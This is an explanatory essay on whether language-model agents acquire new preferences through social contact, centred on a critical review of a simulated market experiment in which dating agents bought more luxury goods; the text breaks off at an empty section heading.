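# Do Language-Model Agents Form New Preferences Through Social Interaction?

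## What a preference is in a language-model agent, and what could change it

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives a language model a description of a situation and stored notes about earlier events, and the model responds with an action or a reply. Researchers use populations of such agents to simulate towns, markets and social networks. Each agent usually starts with a persona, a short written description of a character's background, traits and formative memories, but researchers don't script what the agent does after that.

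Suppose an agent's persona is a thrifty schoolteacher who keeps a budget and mends old coats. On the first simulated day, the agent buys bread and a notebook. Over the next few evenings it talks with other agents, one of whom gets compliments on a designer handbag. On the fourth day it starts bidding for the handbag, although its persona doesn't mention handbags. This example is invented, but in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across a simulated population, where agents who went on dates with one another bought more luxury goods than agents who met nobody. The agent in the example may have formed a new preference. Or the leaning may have already been present in the persona or in what the model learned during training, and the conversations only brought it out.

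### Wanting, saying and choosing

Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff's *Preferences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is a judgment of value rather than a belief about facts, and it belongs to someone, unlike the claim that X is simply better. It also always compares one thing with another, so "The teacher likes the handbag" doesn't state a preference in this sense. The teacher has to rank the handbag above something else, such as the money in the bank or the winter coat that the money would buy.

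A stated preference is what an agent says it favours when asked, and a revealed preference is what its choices imply it favours. Revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed to define preference through choice and leave mental states out of economics, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". In the simplest version, if someone takes X from a set of options that also contains Y, then X counts as at least as good as Y for that person. The weak axiom of revealed preference adds a consistency rule, which is that someone who picks X when Y is available should not pick Y instead of X from another set that contains both.

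The teacher breaks that rule. On Monday the agent kept its money and left the handbag, but on Thursday, with the same price and the same cash, it bought the handbag. These choices violate the axiom, but the axiom can't be used to distinguish an inconsistent chooser from one whose preferences have changed. Describing a change in preferences therefore requires another theory. Most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's approach, and the prevailing view today is that preferences are psychological states and choices are evidence of them.

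An agent's statements and choices can also suggest different preferences. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the agent design relevant here, describes 25 agents that lived in a small town for two simulated days. Twelve were invited to a Valentine's Day party and five came. In interviews, three of the seven absentees cited conflicts, while the other four expressed interest in the party but had not planned to go. Those four agents' answers suggest that they preferred the party, but their behavior suggests that they preferred something else. They may also have failed to retrieve the invitation from memory at the right time, in which case their absence is not evidence about their preferences.

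When a person says what they prefer, we can treat the answer as a report from introspection or as behaviour that privacy, status or pretence may influence. For a language-model agent, it is safer to treat the answer as behaviour, because the same model produces both the agent's answers and its purchases, each from a prompt that the program assembles for the occasion.

### Whether tastes change at all

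Economists call a preference endogenous when the process under study shapes it, and exogenous when it is set outside that process. For most of the discipline's history, they assumed preferences were exogenous. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) argued instead that markets and other institutions not only allocate goods but also influence what people come to value. He defines preferences as "reasons for behavior", meaning attributes of a person that, together with beliefs and capacities, explain what the person does in a given situation. These include cravings, habits, moral commitments and ways of interpreting a situation.

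He also requires a preference to persist over time and across situations, because otherwise it explains nothing. A clerk who works hard because the manager is watching is responding to an incentive, but if the clerk keeps working hard in places with no manager, the job has changed the clerk's preferences. He thinks much of this learning is unintended. People come to like what they meet often, they conform, and they bring their opinions into line with what they already do. A factory worker who becomes a foreman, for example, soon holds a foreman's views. He cites an experiment in which less than four hours of assigned tasks shifted subjects' attitudes on matters the tasks did not cover. He concedes that for most of the effects he lists, the evidence would not convince a confirmed sceptic.

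The sceptics' classic text is Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, and they compare them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year. When behaviour changes, the economist should keep looking for a change in prices, incomes, information or skill. Their device is to say that people do not ultimately want the goods they buy. They want things they produce from those goods with their own time and ability:

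U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ)

Here each Z is a "commodity" that the household produces for itself, such as health, music appreciation or social distinction. The function U stays fixed, but the effective cost of producing each Z, called its shadow price, changes.

Both camps discuss the person who grows fond of classical music. For Bowles, someone notices that aficionados seem to enjoy it, learns to appreciate it, and ends up with a new taste. Stigler and Becker say the person wanted music appreciation, M, all along, and produces it from listening time t and a stock of musical skill S:

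M = M(t, S), where today's S depends on past values of M and on education

Each concert adds to a person's stock of listening experience, which makes each later hour of listening yield more appreciation. Because the same appreciation now takes less time, the person consumes more of it. The two accounts imply the same ticket purchases but differ on whether the person's tastes have changed.

They explain fashion the same way. Fashion goods produce social distinction, R = D + h, where R is distinction, D is the part that comes from a person's social environment, and h is the part that comes from the person's own efforts. When acquaintances dress better, D falls, and the person has to spend more to make up the loss. On this account, the teacher with the handbag wants distinction as much as before but now has acquaintances who dress better. Bowles is less help with this case than his title suggests,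 because he expressly sets aside bandwagon effects and emulation of the rich to concentrate on institutions. Cross and colleagues use his term for the process in which social interaction shapes desires, and apply it to the kind of case he left out.

Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot prove their position directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. Its weakness is that a theorist who may posit an unseen commodity and an unseen stock of skill can explain nearly any change in behaviour without a change in taste. They reply that prices and incomes at least constrain such explanations, whereas a "change of taste" can explain anything. On the other side, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists four reasons to think human preferences do change: explanations that assume change often succeed, behaviour varies with bodily states such as blood sugar and hormone levels,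 people notice the change in themselves, and ideas like self-restraint make little sense without it. Not much of this transfers to a language-model agent, which has no hormones and whose self-observation is more generated text. Mostly the first reason still applies, so the choice between the two positions rests mainly on which one better predicts the agents' behaviour.

### How an agent gets from a persona to a purchase

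Agents do have one advantage over people as objects of study, which is that anyone with access to the program can inspect the parts.

The lowest level is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model continues any text. They carry the pretrained prior, the leaning a model brings before any persona or conversation. This prior sometimes shows through an agent's persona. In Smallville, which ran on a version of ChatGPT, an agent described a neighbour named Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*.

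Each agent has a persona in addition to the model's weights. Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph per character. The pharmacist John Lin, for example, loves to help people, lives with his wife and son, and thinks well of the man next door. The software splits his paragraph at the semicolons into ten pieces and stores them as his first memories.

The memory itself is a long list of plain-text records with timestamps, covering what the agent has perceived, said, done and planned. It soon outgrows what a prompt can usefully hold, so a retrieval step scores every record against the current situation:

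score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each simulated hour since the program last retrieved the record, so a record that goes a day without being retrieved keeps about 89 per cent of its recency score. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the record is new; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to the current situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, gives them equal weight, and puts as many of the highest-scoring records into the prompt as will fit.

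How an agent retrieves memories matters for its preferences. A memory of an emotionally charged social encounter ranks above one of a trip to the grocer. And because each retrieval resets a memory's recency, a memory that has been retrieved once is more likely to be retrieved again.

Reflection is the step that turns events into something closer to an attitude. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a simulated day, the program gives the model the latest 100 records and prompts it for the three most salient questions those records could answer. It then retrieves material on each question, prompts the model for general insights with the supporting records, and stores the insights as new memories. Later reflections can build on earlier ones. Park and colleagues asked one agent, a student named Klaus, to choose an acquaintance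 to spend an hour with. Working from raw observations, the agent named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour it met often but only in passing. With reflections available, it had stored conclusions that Klaus was passionate about research and that Maria shared this interest, and it named Maria. The persona and weights were the same in both cases, so a few stored sentences were enough to change the stated preference. This is a single example without statistics, but it shows the mechanism clearly.

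In the last step, the program assembles a prompt from a summary of the character, the time, the current situation and the retrieved memories, and the model writes what the agent does next. That action becomes another record. Cross and colleagues built their agents in a different framework, Concordia, where the model first answers three questions: what sort of situation the agent is in, what sort of person the agent is, and how someone like that would act here. A week of conversation could change the second answer, perhaps from "a careful saver" to "a careful saver with an eye for good design", and the agent would bid accordingly.

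Neither design retrains the model during a simulation, so its weights stay fixed. The persona paragraph also stays unchanged, though its influence on the agent depends on where the program stores it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that anchors behaviour by including a short file with the character's name, traits and lifestyle in every prompt. In Park and colleagues' account, the persona only supplies starting memories, such as John Lin's ten, which make up a shrinking share of the agent's records. Park and colleagues expect the character summary to evolve because the program keeps regenerating it from those records. Even then, only stored text has changed. If the teacher's leaning towards handbags is new, a researcher could in principle find and delete the sentences that carry it, put the agent back in the same market and see the teacher's earlier preferences return,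 which is impossible in studies of human taste.

### Three sources of a choice

A choice by such an agent can therefore draw on the pretrained prior, on the persona and on accumulated memory. Write θ for the weights, p for the persona, m for the retrieved memories and c for the current situation, including prices and cash. The chance that the agent takes action a is then

P(a | c, θ, p, m)

This is close to a literal description of the machinery, since a language model does output probabilities for the next piece of text and the program samples from them. Cross and colleagues state their central hypothesis in a shorter form, p(aₛ | c, mₛ) > p(aₛ | c): a status-signalling action aₛ becomes more probable once the agent holds social memories mₛ, such as having seen a date's watch. Their formula leaves the weights and the persona in the background. Spelling them out makes it plain that they are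 constants. For the teacher, the quantity of interest is

P(bid | c, θ, p, m on day 4) − P(bid | c, θ, p, m on day 1)

and with c held still, only memory can account for a difference.

In a running market, an agent's circumstances, c, change as prices move and agents spend their money, so separate tests are needed to distinguish a change in preference from a change in circumstances. A single bid is also poor evidence of a new preference. An agent with a constant 3 per cent chance of bidding in each round will, more likely than not, bid at least once in 25 rounds, and an observer who sees only that bid may mistake it for a change in preference.

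The three sources interact, which also makes it hard to credit a preference to memory alone. A stored line about a date who admired a Chanel bag raises the chance of a bid partly because the model has already learned in training what Chanel is and how people in stories behave after such a compliment. The same line about a brand of gravel would presumably have less effect.

Isabella, the agent who hosted the party in Smallville, is an example. Other agents kept suggesting ideas for the event that did not fit Isabella's persona, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking session, but the agent rarely turned one down. Park and colleagues report that the interests of others shaped Isabella's own over time, and that the agent professed to be very interested in English literature when asked about it. They suspect the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow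 requests and tends to make it agreeable. If they are right, the agent got the topic from memory and its readiness to go along from the prior. The result looks like both a preference formed through social contact and politeness learned in training, and we can't tell how much of each it is from one anecdote with no comparison group.

### Whether to call it a preference

If the leaning is real, new and carried entirely by memory, it could well qualify as a preference under Bowles's definition, because it is an attribute of the agent that helps account for what the agent does. Whether it passes his test of persistence depends on when the memory is retrieved. The bare record of a compliment about a handbag will score high for retrieval when a handbag is for sale and low otherwise, so it looks like a response to circumstances. A stored reflection that the teacher values beautiful things would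 also be relevant in a furniture shop or an art gallery, and would behave much more like a taste. Cross and colleagues would go further, because their theory describes humans, too, as "culturally trained generative models" that complete patterns from what they have observed. On their view, a person's fondness for handbags has the same structure as the agent's.

Others would not attribute preferences to language-model agents in the mental sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry groups machines with plants and institutions as things that lack states of mind. Their preferences can only be reconstructed from their choices. Park and colleagues say that describing their agents as doing things is a shorthand, and they compare the agents to animated Disney characters.

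Another objection does not depend on any view about minds. In Stigler and Becker's music example, a fixed function is applied to a growing stock of past experience, so behaviour changes while tastes do not. An agent can be described the same way, with the weights as the function and the memory file as the stock. Someone who agrees with Stigler and Becker could therefore say that an agent's tastes never change. But then all agents running on the same model have the same tastes, even if one is a miser and another a spendthrift. Stigler and Becker might accept this, since they thought people were much the same underneath, but it makes the word "taste" useless for describing what a persona gives an agent.

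A forged memory may be the hardest case for either side. Park and colleagues warn that a carefully worded conversation could convince an agent of a past event that never happened. A researcher could skip the conversation and type into the file that the teacher has come to love designer handbags. The teacher's next bid might be identical to one made after four evenings of talk. The typed sentence created a preference if a preference is whatever disposes an agent to choose. But if a preference has to grow out of experience, the sentence only added to the persona, and the four evenings of talk may also have done no more than that.

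## The spending experiment: agents who shop and then go on dates

Cross and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, let populations of agents build memories by meeting one another, and compared their shopping with that of agents who met nobody. Each simulation had 50 buyers with personas from Los Angeles and covered five days, with five rounds of trading a day. In the social condition, every buyer also went on a first date each evening. In the no-social control, buyers only traded. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

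All the agents used Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, inside Concordia, the simulation framework that *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) introduced. Concordia works like a tabletop role-playing game. An agent writes what it is trying to do, and a program called the game master, which also uses a language model, writes what happens. The program can store facts that need exact tracking as separate variables. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) gives the example of an agent's money, which the agent then can't increase just by writing that it has more.

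### One agent's day

Suppose the thrifty schoolteacher from the earlier example joins this market. The agent starts with one cheap garment and a random amount of cash. Cross and colleagues drew the amount from a mixture in which the poorer agents averaged about $500 and the richer ones more than $100,000.

The morning consists of five rounds of trading in food, clothing, gadgets and accessories. Goods come in low, middle and high tiers. The agent doesn't see the tiers, but it can infer much of the same information from prices and short advertisements. The high tier includes a Chanel handbag, a Rolex watch and a Labubu, a collectible plush elf from Pop Mart. These are status goods, which people value largely for what others conclude about the owner.

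Before each bid, the program asks the model Concordia's three questions about the situation, the agent's character and how such a character would act. On the first morning, the model might answer that this is a market with tempting goods and a limited budget, that the teacher is a careful saver who mends old coats, and that someone like that would buy a street taco and save the rest of the money. Another component then picks an item and the highest price the agent will pay. A clearing house sets prices from the bids and the sellers' offers.

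In the afternoon, the game master writes three events that suit the agent's persona, such as a day of lessons and marking. It also takes one unit of food from the agent's stock. If the agent has no food, it receives an observation that it is starving and sick, so every agent has a reason to buy food other than impressing others.

In the evening the game master pairs each man with a woman he has not met before. It describes the place and one item the partner is wearing, which the program picks at random from the clothes and accessories the partner owns. A typical line is "Olivia Perez is wearing a Rolex Watch." The two agents then talk for 80 turns, and no prompt asks them to discuss possessions. Afterwards each writes a reflection on the date. The description, the conversation and the reflection all go into memory, so when the program repeats its three questions the next morning, the retrieved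 text may mention Olivia's watch.

Agents have little exposure to each other's belongings. The first day's trading comes before any date, and the last date comes after the last round of trading, so only four dates can affect what an agent buys. On each of these, the agent sees one item, which may be a cheap one. A partner who owns a T-shirt and a Rolex wears the Rolex about half the time.

The main control removes both the afternoon events and the dates, so Cross and colleagues also tried a version with the events but no dates. They report that its agents behaved much like those in the control, and they leave this version out of their charts.

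### Why a date should change a bid

The three questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, whose "logic of appropriateness" says that people decide what to do by asking what suits someone like them in their situation. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) built a general account of human decisions on this idea in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. Three of them also worked on the dating experiment, so it tests a theory they already favoured.

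This theory treats a person as an actor who predicts what their own character would do next and then does it. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion and model it on how a language model continues a text. In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on the table. She will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him, she becomes more likely to eat the banana. A belief that eating apples is forbidden would also make her more likely to eat the banana, but it would affect what she does with apples elsewhere too, whereas the friend's request matters only for now.

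Both memories change Alice's preference as Leibo and colleagues define it. They say an agent prefers x to y, given some piece of information, if it is at least as likely to choose x as y when someone offers both. This is a weak requirement, since few people would say that a favour to a friend altered Alice's taste in fruit. Bowles certainly wouldn't, because he wanted preferences to persist across situations. An experiment can therefore find a change in preference under this definition and still leave open whether the agents' tastes changed in Bowles's sense.

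The theory does allow for something more like a taste. Someone who keeps hearing encouragement to eat vegetables may come to think "I am a vegetarian", and then recall this thought whenever they consider what kind of person they are. With more repetition, the habit becomes part of the prediction network itself, and the person no longer has to recall anything. Cross and colleagues' agents can only form and recall such thoughts, because Gemma's weights stay fixed during a run.

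The theory's name for the force that spreads a habit is the weight of precedent. Leibo and colleagues define it through an imaginary edit to memory. Take an agent that answers a greeting with "hello", and replace every "hello" in its memories of such occasions with "duck duck duck". If the agent is sensitive to convention, it will now say "duck duck duck". In symbols, let o be the situation, m the memory, a the usual action, a′ the substitute and m′ the edited memory. Two things must hold:

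p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)

p(a′ | o, m′) > p(a | o, m′)

The edit makes the old action less likely than before and the new action more likely than the old one. Editing only some of the memories shows how strong the precedent is. The weight of precedent is the smallest fraction of relevant memories that must be edited for the agent's chance of taking the new action to exceed a chosen level.

Cross and colleagues' conjecture, p(aₛ | c, mₛ) > p(aₛ | c), applies this idea to luxury goods. They expect a loop in which one agent buys a bag, a date notices and perhaps compliments it, and both store the episode. The date then has a precedent for buying such a bag, and the owner has a reason to buy another.

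The conjecture is looser than the definition behind it, which requires changing one memory and keeping everything else the same. The experiment adds whole evenings of text, and the handbag is only a small part of that text. A closer test would change "Rolex Watch" to "plain steel watch" throughout an agent's stored dates and run the next morning's market again. That is easy to do with text files, but Cross and colleagues don't report doing it.

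Agents in the control condition have precedents too, because Leibo and colleagues' formal definition includes an agent's own past actions as well as other people's. An agent that has spent 15 rounds alone buying tacos has 15 precedents for buying tacos. If the theory is right, the gap between the two conditions could come partly from solitary agents settling into frugal habits and partly from sociable agents picking up expensive ones.

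### What the agents bought

In every comparison, agents with dates chose status goods in a larger share of their spending decisions than agents without dates. The table also includes two additional controls, one with fixed prices and one with invented brands.

| Version of the experiment | Status goods as share of purchases | Status goods as share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, prices free to move | 35% | 31% |
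| No dates, prices free to move | 21% | 12% |
| Dates, prices fixed | 48% | 45% |
| No dates, prices fixed | none reported | none reported |
| Dates, invented brands | 29% | 33% |
| No dates, invented brands | 18% | 19% |

In the main comparison, the difference in purchases, 35 per cent against 21, would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The difference in bids is proportionally larger, with a share more than two and a half times the control's. Bids are probably the better guide to what agents want, because a purchase also requires winning. When many agents bid for the same few bags, most lose, and their interest shows up only in the bids. But an agent that bids and loses in five consecutive rounds is counted five times.

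These are shares, so they would also rise if sociable agents bought less of everything else. Status goods made up about a fifth of purchases even among agents that had never met anyone, so the personas, the adverts and Gemma's existing associations with Chanel can lead agents to buy many luxury goods without any dating.

The difference in prices is more dramatic, but there is less evidence for it. Cross and colleagues show price charts for one run that they consider representative, using the lowest price any seller asks. In the social condition, the Chanel bag's price jumped on the second day, straight after the first round of dates, and the Labubu's price also climbed steeply. Without dates, the Chanel bag slowly got cheaper and the Labubu stayed near its low starting price. The Rolex, a Longchamp bag and a Burberry jacket also went up in the social run. A Beanie Baby, which the researchers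 had included as a cheap substitute for the Labubu, rose from $9 to $200 by the fifth day.

The price of a MacBook also rose sharply in that run. This is hard to explain, because the descriptions that open each date cover only clothes and accessories, so no agent ever saw its date carrying one. The laptop may have come up in conversation, or a few rich agents may have bid against each other for it. Cross and colleagues say the MacBook's price rose sharply only in that run, while the prices of visible goods rose more consistently. The luxury good that ended up most expensive varied from run to run. The researchers read this as a sign that the winner is arbitrary, as it often is in fashion. That seems fair, because a preference that came straight from the model's training would more likely favour the same item each time.

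To see how the interest spread, the researchers had a language model classify the conversations. Fashion came up in 85.6 per cent of dates and a specific item in 48.8 per cent. The fashion figure is less impressive because every date opened with a sentence about someone's clothes. In about half of the dates, nobody mentioned a particular item. If those dates affected later bids for it, the effect must have come from the opening description alone or from a later reflection that mentioned the item. The study doesn't separate the effect of seeing a bag from the effect of talking about it.

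The most common themes in the agents' conversations were authenticity versus performance, psychology and the self, and social commentary, and most of the talk was not about shopping. In one published excerpt, agents named Ulysses Vance and Lily Martin discuss the emptiness of Disneyland and the "commodification of experience" on their first date. Cross and colleagues see this as a subtler kind of signalling, in which people show good taste by looking down on mindless consumers. They may be right, but this makes their explanation hard to refute, because praise for a handbag and contempt for consumerism both count as evidence of status-seeking. The purchases are better evidence of status-seeking than this reading of the dialogue.

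### When demand seems to rise with price

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people want when the price goes up by one per cent. Cross and colleagues estimated it for each item by fitting a line to the logarithms of price and quantity over the course of the simulation:

ln Q = k + e · ln P

Here Q is the quantity, P the price, k a constant and e the elasticity. If the price rises by 10 per cent, the equation predicts a quantity 1.10ᵉ times as large. For food, e was −3.08, so a 10 per cent price rise went with about 25 per cent less demand (1.10 to the power −3.08 is about 0.75). For gadgets, e was −4.22, so the same rise went with about a third less demand. Demand for cheap clothing and accessories was the most sensitive to price, with an elasticity of −12.27. It makes sense that demand for food was the least sensitive of these, because agents that skip food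 get a message about starving.

For the Labubu, e was +1.45, so a 10 per cent price rise went with about 15 per cent more demand. Cross and colleagues describe this as a textbook signature of a Veblen good, a product that people want more when it costs more because the cost is part of its appeal.

The number alone doesn't support that conclusion. Market data contain only the prices and quantities at which trades happen, and both can rise because demand has increased. Suppose that on Monday buyers want 20 − P dolls at price P, and sellers offer P dolls. Then 10 dolls sell at a price of 10. By Wednesday a craze has raised demand to 30 − P, so 15 dolls sell at a price of 15. Fitting a line to the logarithms of these two points gives an elasticity of +1. Yet on both days, buyers would have wanted fewer dolls at a higher price. The line describes supply, because only demand changed.

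To estimate how buyers respond to price, researchers need the price to change for a reason unrelated to how much people want the doll. Economists studying real markets look for causes such as a tax or a shipwreck, while someone running a simulation could set prices at random. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from this experiment whether price drives demand or the reverse.

The Labubu was also picked out from many items, which makes a chance result more likely. With four categories and three tiers, the experiment must have produced at least a dozen elasticity estimates. If none of twelve goods responded to price, there would still be a 46 per cent chance that at least one would pass the p < 0.05 threshold, as the Labubu did. The problem is not quite that serious, since most goods had clearly negative slopes and a positive one stands out. But successive rounds in one run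 are not independent, and two series that both drift upwards will correlate whatever the reason. Mid- and high-quality clothing and accessories as a group had an elasticity of −6.64, making them more price-sensitive than food, so luxury goods as a class behaved quite conventionally and the Labubu was an exception.

### Holding prices still

The fixed-price control addresses whether high prices create demand or demand raises prices. Cross and colleagues use it to challenge costly signalling theory, which biologists developed to explain displays like the peacock's tail. The theory holds that a signal is credible because it is costly to fake, so a Chanel bag impresses a date because most people can't afford one. Cross and colleagues object that accents, slang and team colours cost almost nothing and still work as signals. They add that the theory can't explain why people settle on one arbitrary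 token, such as a Labubu, when plenty of other things cost about as much. They think talk creates demand, which then raises the price.

In this control the agents still went on dates, but sellers could not raise any price above its starting level. Cross and colleagues reasoned that if agents wanted luxury goods because they were expensive or rising in price, demand should collapse. Instead it grew, with status goods making up 48 per cent of purchases and 45 per cent of bids.

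This is good evidence that agents don't need to see a price climb to want something. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that high prices make them want things. A Chanel bag at its starting price still costs far more than a canvas tote, and Gemma's training data already links Chanel with high prices. The researchers would have had to sell the bag for the price of the tote to remove cost as a signal.

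The result also weakens the case for calling the Labubu a Veblen good. If agents wanted it because others had it, and its price rose only because of that, then the high price was not what attracted them. Economists would call this a bandwagon effect. Cross and colleagues can't easily argue both that hype drove the price and that the Labubu was a true Veblen good.

Cross and colleagues did not report a fixed-price version without dates. The fixed-price agents differed from the control agents both in going on dates and in facing prices that could not rise, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of these differences. Cheaper luxury goods would presumably sell better even to agents who never dated. Cross and colleagues make a similar point when they say that rising prices in the main experiment held purchases down.

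The lack of a fixed-price version without dates probably matters less than it might seem. Fixing prices makes a difference only where they would otherwise have risen, and in the published charts for the control, the Chanel bag got cheaper and the Labubu's price stayed the same. A fixed-price version without dates would therefore probably have ended up close to the control's 21 and 12 per cent. This inference rests on two goods in one run, and ten more runs would have settled it. Still, it suggests that much of the large gap between 12 and 45 per cent of bids is due to the dates, and that low prices alone didn't produce it.

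### Brands that don't exist

The remaining control addresses associations from pretraining. Gemma's training data included a lot of text about Chanel and Rolex, so the dates may only have brought out associations it already had. Cross and colleagues reran the experiment with made-up products, such as the "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" and the "Auric Meridian Watch", and kept the tiers, price points and advert style the same.

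Dates still raised purchases of status goods from 18 to 29 per cent and bids from 19 to 33 per cent. The increase in purchases was 11 percentage points, compared with 14 for real brands, and the increase in bids was 14 points, compared with 19. Roughly three quarters of the effect therefore remained without famous brand names. Cross and colleagues' main conclusion, that bias from training can't be the only cause, holds up if "bias" means bias towards particular brands.

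They go further when they say that the invented brands had no prior cultural capital. A French-sounding name on a handbag has plenty, and so does "Auric", which means golden. "Serrurier" is French for locksmith, but it still sounds expensive. The adverts were written to resemble those for real luxury goods, and the prices were just as high. A language model can easily infer that a Serrurier handbag is a luxury product, even if it has never seen the name used for a handbag.

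The agents without dates put 19 per cent of their bids on invented status goods, more than the 12 per cent that equivalent agents put on real ones. The cues in the catalogue and the model's general idea of luxury were therefore enough to attract solitary agents to luxury goods without famous names. Cross and colleagues make nearly the same point when they write that agents with an internalised schema of status symbols can fill in new tokens.

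A more demanding test would separate the cues from the exposure by giving the plain names and prices to half the goods that agents see on dates. Researchers could then check whether a drab $12 umbrella becomes desirable once enough partners carry one. The Beanie Baby that rose from $9 to $200 hints that it might, since it started cheap. But that is one toy in one run, and the Beanie Baby craze of the 1990s is famous, so the model had a precedent for that as well.

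### Whether Gemma had heard of Labubu

Cross and colleagues also cite the Labubu as evidence that the agents went beyond their training. They write that the toy was not well known before the model's knowledge cutoff and became a worldwide craze afterward, in 2025. If so, the agents arrived on their own at a fashion that people adopted only later.

The dates don't quite support this. Gemma 3's training data runs to August 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3* (2025). In April 2024, Lisa of the K-pop group Blackpink posted a picture of herself with a Labubu. Within weeks, Nation Thailand's *Doll mania* (2024) reported that the post had raised prices by 400 per cent and that the most popular series had sold out. The Los Angeles Times' *Overnight lines, mall fights and instant sellouts* (2024) dates the start of a global buying frenzy to the same month and says every release since had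 sold out. Pop Mart's revenue from plush toys rose by nearly 1,000 per cent in the first half of 2024, before the cutoff.

Gemma could therefore have learned that the Labubu was a coveted collectible, but it's unclear how much it learned. The scenes outside Los Angeles malls that the newspaper describes happened in October, after the cutoff, and most writing about the toy is later still. Four months of coverage, much of it from Asia, is very little compared with a century of writing about Chanel. So the Labubu was obscure relative to the other luxury goods, as Cross and colleagues say, but it wasn't new. Asking Gemma what a Labubu is and what kind of person buys one would have been a quick way to check what it knew.

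The Labubu's success in the simulation would not be much of a forecast even if the model had known nothing about the craze, because the researchers put the toy in the catalogue's top tier when its popularity was already well known. In the charted run, the Beanie Baby also took off, although Beanie Babies did not do especially well in 2025. A real forecast would require a catalogue of obscure products and a prediction recorded before the craze. Cross and colleagues list predicting new behaviour as future work.

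### Limits of one small model

Cross and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Language models give less varied responses than people do, carry biases from their training data, and differ from one another. The agents' memory is also crude compared with human recall, which the researchers suspect is why fashions formed in five days when real ones take months or years. This difference matters a lot for forecasting handbag sales but less for the question of whether agents change, because agents in actual use would have the same crude memory and might shift just as fast.

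The lack of variety is a bigger problem for that question. All 50 buyers run on the same weights and differ only in persona, cash and memories. If Gemma tends to write characters who covet whatever a date was wearing, all 50 buyers will share that tendency, and it will look like a fashion spreading among them. Ten runs show that the result is reliable for Gemma-3-27B, which Google's *Introducing Gemma 3* presented as a model that fits on a single chip, but not whether a larger model would be easier or harder to sway. The code is public, so it would take fairly little work to test this by running the same five days on a different model.

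## Whether the comparison with a control shows a change of taste

Cross and colleagues decided which simulations included dates, so something they added must have caused the gap in spending. But a date changes several things at once for an agent like the thrifty schoolteacher. It gives the teacher someone to impress, puts brand names in its memory, adds pages of text to its file and may hint at what the researchers expect to find. Any of these could raise the teacher's bid for a handbag without giving it a taste for handbags.

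### Four other ways to produce the gap

Agents in the social condition may bid more for luxuries because their situation has changed, even if what they value has not. By the second morning, they remember one date and can expect another, which gives them a reason to dress well that the control agents lack. Stigler and Becker would say that a handbag now produces distinction, which it can't do for an agent who meets nobody. To test this, researchers could announce a date every morning and cancel it every evening, so that agents have the same reason to dress up but never see what a partner is wearing. If these agents bid as much for luxuries as agents who go on dates, anticipation is enough to explain the gap between the social and control conditions. If they bid like the control agents, anticipation explains very little of it. The published price charts can't settle this, because the Chanel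 bag's price jumped on the second day, when agents had both seen a partner's clothes and gained a reason to expect more dates.

Repetition could also explain the higher bids. Language models tend to reuse words from their prompts, so a memory containing "Rolex" might make "Rolex" a likelier answer when the program prompts the agent to say what it wants to buy. A useful control would put the same brand names into agents' memories equally often, but in text with no people in it, such as a warehouse's stock list. If those agents also bid more for Rolexes, the dates affected the bids only by putting the word into the agents' memories.

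An older experiment suggests that repetition is only part of the explanation. In *AFSPP*, He and Zhang (2024) put three GPT-4 agents in a virtual café and counted how often one of them, a student called Anty, chose coffee. They gave Anty's two friends an opinion to voice whenever coffee came up. When the friends had no such opinion, Anty chose coffee in 47 per cent of its decisions. The figure rose to 79 per cent when the friends loved coffee and fell to 20 per cent when they hated it. Anty heard about coffee in both cases, so repetition of the word alone can't explain why its choices moved in opposite directions.

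Besides conversation, the two conditions in the spending experiment also differ in that only the daters have afternoon events and only they get a notice that they are starving when they run out of food. The notices probably make the gap smaller, since they push daters to spend more on food, which leaves a smaller share for luxuries. The version with daily events but no dates behaved much like the control, which suggests that the other afternoon events don't explain the gap. This evidence would be stronger with numbers, because the paper's "similar" could include a difference of several percentage points.

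Even in that version, only the daters have 80 turns of talk and a written reflection. A longer or more emotional file might change an agent's choices whatever the file is about. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) found that minor rewording of the prompts, and even extra white space, changed how simulated social networks of language-model agents behaved. Newer models may be less sensitive to such changes, but matching the two conditions for length and wording takes little effort. In a good placebo evening, two agents would talk for 80 turns about a power cut, with no description of anyone's clothes, and then write a reflection on it.

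Finally, the model may infer the study's purpose. Psychologists use the term demand characteristics for cues that reveal an experiment's purpose and lead participants to behave as they think the experimenter wants. Gemma's training data presumably includes a good deal about conspicuous consumption, and a market full of designer handbags, followed by a date whose watch the game master points out, could easily evoke that topic. Agents in the control see the handbags but never the date, so the model may infer the purpose only in the dating condition, which could by itself create a gap in bids. Researchers could show Gemma the prompts from each condition and ask it to name the study's aim. They could also tell some of the solitary agents that the study concerns status symbols. If that alone raised their bids to the daters' level, the dates might be affecting bids only by revealing the study's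 purpose.

### Separating what agents see from what they talk about

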